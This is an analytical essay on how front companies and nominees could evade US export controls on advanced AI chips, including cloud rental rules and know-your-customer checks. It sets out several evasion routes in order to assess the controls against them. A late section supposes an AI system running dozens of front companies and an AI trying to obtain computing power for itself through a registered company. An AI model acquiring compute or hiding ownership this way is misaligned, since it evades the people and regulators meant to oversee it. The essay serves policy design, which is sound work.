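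For years American export rules did not restrict most rental of computing capacity. BIS had advised that providing this capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could rent them abroad, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries became major buyers of the chips.

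Renting makes it easier to pass on the use of a chip, but it also makes forfeiture much easier to carry out, provided that somebody works out who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that an exported chip cannot be recalled, while a data centre can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time.

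### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 BIS extended its controls to remote users. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. A company counts as being from one of these places if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, would exceed the limit.

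The seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, which must cover who owns and controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A customer using a false name therefore has to satisfy both the data centre and its supplier. This is more demanding than the Diffusion Rule's certificate, although both companies would earn money from the sale.

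The rule also covers several ways of splitting or disguising use. Separate sites count together if they are linked and operate as a single pool of compute. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says it can apply if an independent customer uses the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre needs permission if it later puts chips it already has to a restricted use. A nominee who passed the check on the day of delivery would therefore still be bound by the rule.

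However, the limit applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones, and not to each user. Without using nominees, a Chinese company could rent 757 H200s at each of 20 unconnected data centres, or 15,140 in all, and stay within the 12 million TPP limit at every site, as long as other restricted users there did not push the total over it. Each site would need enough other customers, because BIS interprets an older rule as covering a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. The company would also struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips would have to work together and the sites would then count as linked. But it could use the chips to run finished models, since each site can answer users' requests separately.

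The rule also does not cover renting from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the seller reports the arrangement. A customer could say it was building a recommendation system and then train a chatbot, so someone would need to check how the chips were used.

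The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS now maintains that part of the restriction has applied since 2023. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) reports that in October 2023 BIS was still considering how to respond to cloud rental, which suggests that BIS did not then think its rules covered the practice. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The DISH case showed that American courts may refuse to let an agency punish a company that lacked fair notice of a rule. A data centre could raise that defence over past rentals, though it would be weaker for rentals after November 2026.

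### One company under both rules

Suppose Kestrel, an invented cloud company in Singapore, buys 1,000 H200s for a data centre in Japan. Two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30 and 19 per cent of Kestrel. A Singaporean businessman named Tan owns the other 51 per cent. The larger Chinese shareholder lent Tan the money for his shares, can buy them from him for one dollar, and chooses Kestrel's chief executive.

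If the Affiliates Rule were in force, it would not automatically cover Kestrel, because the listed companies own only 49 per cent. Their influence would be a warning sign that the exporter would have to investigate before selling. If the smaller Chinese shareholder bought one more percentage point from Tan, the rule would cover Kestrel, although the purchase would barely change who ran the company.

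Under the November rule, the 1,000 chips amount to 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. The customer checks must cover control, and Holland & Knight think BIS may consider control when deciding who the ultimate parent is. On that reading, the loan, the option and the choice of chief executive would probably bring Kestrel within the rule if the data centre found out about them, even though Kestrel's Singapore base and Tan's majority stake might suggest that it has no Chinese parent.

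Small changes to the facts affect the two rules differently.

| Facts | Affiliates Rule, if in force | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | Not covered, but a warning sign | Probably covered because of Chinese control |
| The listed shareholders own 50% instead of 49% | Covered | Probably covered, as before |
| Tan used his own money and runs Kestrel independently | Not covered, but a warning sign | Probably not covered unless Chinese companies use the chips |
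| Tan owns all of Kestrel and rents all 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | Not covered | Covered |
| Kestrel has only 700 chips | Not covered, but a warning sign | Below the threshold unless other restricted users take the total above it |

The November rule covers hidden control better, but it requires much more information. An exporter can often check a 50 per cent shareholding in company records, while the option over Tan's shares might be recorded only in a private document. The Affiliates Rule is broader in one respect, because it covers listed owners from any country, whereas the November rule depends on where the user or its parent is based.

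### Know-your-customer checks for compute providers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and Egan and Heim propose that compute providers do the same for customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models. Providers already record the hours each customer uses a chip for billing, and they can use those hours to estimate the total calculations performed. Providers would report customers who fit a high-risk profile, and the government could order them to refuse service.

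In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed customer checks for American cloud companies. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that the companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, ensure that foreign resellers ran similar checks, and report certain training of large AI models. The proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The proposal would have covered American providers, whose domestic data centres the November 2026 rule leaves out. But foreign customers would have had a reason to hire an American company as a front, just as smugglers allegedly used straw purchasers posing as American buyers.

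Since nominees can pass identity checks, a provider would also need to know who pays the bill, who gives technical instructions and who receives the finished model. Some of this is easier to find in cloud computing than in fishing. If five supposedly independent customers log in from the same office, run the same private software and send their results to the same server, the provider has good reason to suspect a common owner. This doesn't prove control, since all five might have hired the same contractor, but it gives an investigator a lead.

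A hidden owner could split its computing among several providers, and no single provider might see enough to notice. Suppose providers must report customers who use more than 1 million chip-hours, and a hidden owner needs 4 million. Five front companies could each use 800,000 chip-hours at a different provider, and no provider would file a report. Egan and Heim recognise this kind of evasion and recommend that providers cooperate with one another and with the government. The government would need to explain how providers can share information without breaking competition law. As with the 20 data centres, splitting the work is harder for a single training run than for answering users' requests, which Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover.

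Providers also have a commercial reason not to examine large customers too closely, since they may lose the contract to a less careful rival. Nvidia, for example, rated the risk of diversion as low in all of its released licence applications. Customer checks would therefore work better if the authority tested providers with false applications, as Findley and his colleagues did with company formation firms, and published the results.

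### China's variable interest entities

The closest precedent for rights to offer AI to the public is China's internet industry, where founders or other Chinese citizens hold the shares in licensed companies that foreign investors control by contract. Accountants call the licensed company a variable interest entity, because the group that controls it takes its profits and losses without owning its shares. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all grew using versions of this arrangement.

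The arrangement meets most of the six conditions. The licences were extremely valuable, and an eligibility rule kept foreign investors out. The founders were eligible and willing to hold the shares, and the contracts separated the profits from the licence. However, officials could see who controlled the large companies, because the groups disclosed their contracts to stock market investors, and they still didn't revoke the licences. In 2015 China's commerce ministry published a draft law that would have determined a company's nationality partly by who controlled it, including through contracts. China left that test out of the Foreign Investment Law it passed in 2019.

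By then some of the country's most important companies depended on the arrangement, which probably made enforcement unattractive. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if it tolerated nominees at first and millions of people came to rely on their services. The precedent also shows that a government can know about fronting and choose to allow it, so disclosure is not always enough.

The Chinese companies also show that a nominee may be able to take the business. In 2011 Yahoo, then a major shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, had passed to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma argued that Alipay needed to be fully Chinese-owned to obtain a payment licence, and the shareholders later negotiated compensation. The contracts had not kept Alipay in the group, but they gave the foreign shareholders a basis for demanding payment because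 everyone had acknowledged their interest, and a secret owner would have been in a much worse position to do so.

Variable interest entities mainly let a company that is ineligible for a licence operate through one that is eligible. They are not evidence that one hidden owner collected many internet licences. But a listed Chinese company might be able to get round the Affiliates Rule with the same kind of contracts, which Chinese businesses have relied on for over 20 years.

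### Deployment rights under a cap

No jurisdiction appears to limit how many companies may offer general-purpose AI systems, so the use of nominees to gather deployment rights is still hypothetical. China requires many public AI services to register with the government before they launch, and the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it considers high-risk. Both can keep a product off the market, but neither limits the number of approvals. Without such a limit, a developer in good standing would gain nothing from holding approvals under several names, though a developer banned by the regulator might use a nominee to return to the market.

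This would change if a government issued a limited number of licences. Suppose it gives ten companies one licence each to offer advanced AI systems, and each company serves a tenth of the market. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is then 1,000. If one developer secretly controls four of the licence holders, it serves 40 per cent of the market and the true index is 2,200. Customers could switch between the four brands without realising they were still dealing with the same owner.

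The hidden developer could supply the other three companies' AI model, run their servers and take 90 per cent of their revenue as a fee, all without owning shares in them. Many honest companies also sell services built on someone else's model, so if the regulator's tests showed four services running the same model, that would prove only that they had the same supplier. A better test is whether each licence holder could change suppliers at a reasonable cost, set its own prices and keep the profit if it did well.

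A cap on how many users each company could serve would create a similar incentive. If the cap were 10 million, a successful developer could get round it by launching the same system under another company's name. Extra names would no longer help if the government instead capped the number of users per model, counted across every brand. But the developer might then make slightly different versions of the model and present them as separate products.

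### How the designs compare

The table applies the six conditions to three designs and to the hypothetical cap on deployment licences.

| Condition | Diffusion Rule's small orders | Chip sales under the Affiliates Rule | Cloud rental under the November rule | Capped deployment licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High licence rent | Likely for buyers who wanted more than their allowance | Likely for listed companies | Likely while restricted companies want more advanced chips than they can buy | Depends on how few licences exist |
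| Cap or eligibility rule | Yearly limit and nationality rule | Listed companies and their affiliates | Nationality rule with a limit per data centre | Limit per company |
| Cheap eligible identities | Companies are cheap, but the chips are not | New companies with 49% listed ownership are cheap | Customer accounts are cheap | Depends on the evidence required |
| Use separable from holding | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the rule covers remote users | Yes, through supply contracts |
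| Poor sight of control | Yes | Yes, beyond shareholdings | Partly, because private companies do the checking | Yes, unless officials review contracts |
| Weak forfeiture | Yes, once the chips have left | Yes, once the chips have left | No, if the provider cuts off access | Possibly, if many people rely on the service |

The small-order exception comes closest to meeting all six conditions, although the cost of the chips would have kept out anyone without a lot of money. The November rule is stronger than the two older designs on control and forfeiture. It could still fail if data centres' checks are weak or if customers spread their use across many sites.

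A capped deployment scheme would be most vulnerable to nominees if officials approved applicants on paperwork alone, without reading their supply contracts. It would be less vulnerable if each applicant had to show that it had its own staff, paying customers and a realistic way to change suppliers. Officials would also have to prepare for revocation, for example by arranging for another company to take over the service, so that a nominee could not keep its licence just because many people used its service.

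### Companies run by AI

AI could make nominee companies cheaper to run. A convincing front needs a website, accounts, business plans and someone to answer officials' questions. A hidden owner might once have hired people to do this for each company, but an AI system could now do much of the work for dozens of them. For example, it could have quickly built a much more convincing website for New Matrix, the server assembler with the empty office. In the lottery model, cutting the cost of a nominee application from $50,000 to $10,000 raises the most profitable number of nominees from 41 to 216.

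AI could also reduce the hidden owner's dependence on people who know about the arrangement. Any of 50 human managers could report it or demand more money, whereas an AI system could run all 50 companies without being given a share of the profits. The law would normally still require people to act as directors or own the shares, so the hidden owner would still need nominees. But they would have less to do and might know very little, so it would be harder for them to take over the business.

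Egan and Heim mention a related danger, that an AI system might try to obtain computing power for itself. They suggest that providers verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop an AI system with no legal identity, but not one that used a properly registered company with a paid director. The check would be more useful if providers had to speak to a person who was responsible for the company and understood what it was using the chips for.

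There is little evidence yet that AI-run companies have served as licence fronts. Their effect would vary between schemes. Written applications would become a weaker test, much as the application mills made the FCC's engineering requirements easier to meet. Meeting a requirement for a fishing boat, a factory lease or a high-capacity electricity connection would cost about as much as before. A hidden owner who used one AI system for 50 companies might leave a clearer trail, since the same account would pay for all of it.

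### Chips, suppliers and electricity

The physical features of compute could make fronting harder than in most of the older schemes. Very few companies design the most advanced chips, so an authority can start from a short list of sellers instead of thousands of fishermen or licence applicants. The chips go into servers that need cooling, fast networks and a reliable power supply, so a hidden owner who invents a customer still needs a real data centre to run thousands of chips every day.

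Electricity use is a good sign of a very large operation but a poor test at the 12 million TPP threshold. If an H200 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, then 758 of them, the number that now exceeds the threshold, use roughly 1 megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 7,100 H200s, more than nine times as many. An ordinary commercial data centre's power use could easily hide a smaller group of restricted users.

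Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help officials detect missing chips, such as when a company reports 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity to run 2,000. They would not show who was using the chips that were present. For example, investigators knew that Megaspeed had imported billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but that did not establish who owned the company.

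Having a small number of suppliers also has a drawback, because each one depends on large customers for its profits and may not want to discover that some of them have the same owner. An authority could reduce this problem by collecting the sales data itself. The November rule partly does this by requiring monthly reports on some sales in five countries, including the quantity of chips and the ultimate parents of everyone involved. If BIS matches those reports with customer records and power use, it may be able to identify groups of nominees that no individual seller would notice.

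### What strict checks cost small companies

An ownership check costs about the same for a small order as for a large one. If a full check takes $20,000 of lawyers' and investigators' time, it adds 20 per cent to the cost for a start-up renting $100,000 of computing power, but only 0.04 per cent for a company spending $50 million. The start-up may also have recent investors and incomplete records, which make it look more like a front for a hidden owner. A cautious provider could turn it away without finding anything wrong.

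Small providers face similar costs. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) responded to the proposed American customer checks on behalf of members that are mostly small and medium-sized businesses. A large cloud company can spread the cost of an investigations team across thousands of customers, while a small one may have to buy reports from an outside firm. The American chip industry's association objected that the Affiliates Rule's broad scope could restrict legitimate trade and help foreign competitors (SIA, 2025). Its members have an interest in selling more chips, but the objection is plausible because exporters can be liable under the rule even if they did not know who owned the customer.

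Exempting small orders reduces these costs but gives hidden owners a reason to split their purchases. An authority can limit this by requiring small customers to fill in a short form with basic information, and keeping the answers in one central record. If several customers later turn out to have the same payer or send data to the same server, officials can investigate them as a group. To avoid detection, a hidden owner would have to keep its companies from sharing anything that a search would find.

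Exemptions based on nationality create a different problem, because a foreign company could try to qualify by putting an American company above it on paper. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller files monthly reports. A Malaysian start-up therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need. The United States is one of the easiest places to buy an untraceable company, and its federal ownership register no longer covers companies formed there, so BIS would need to check where the people who run the business actually work.
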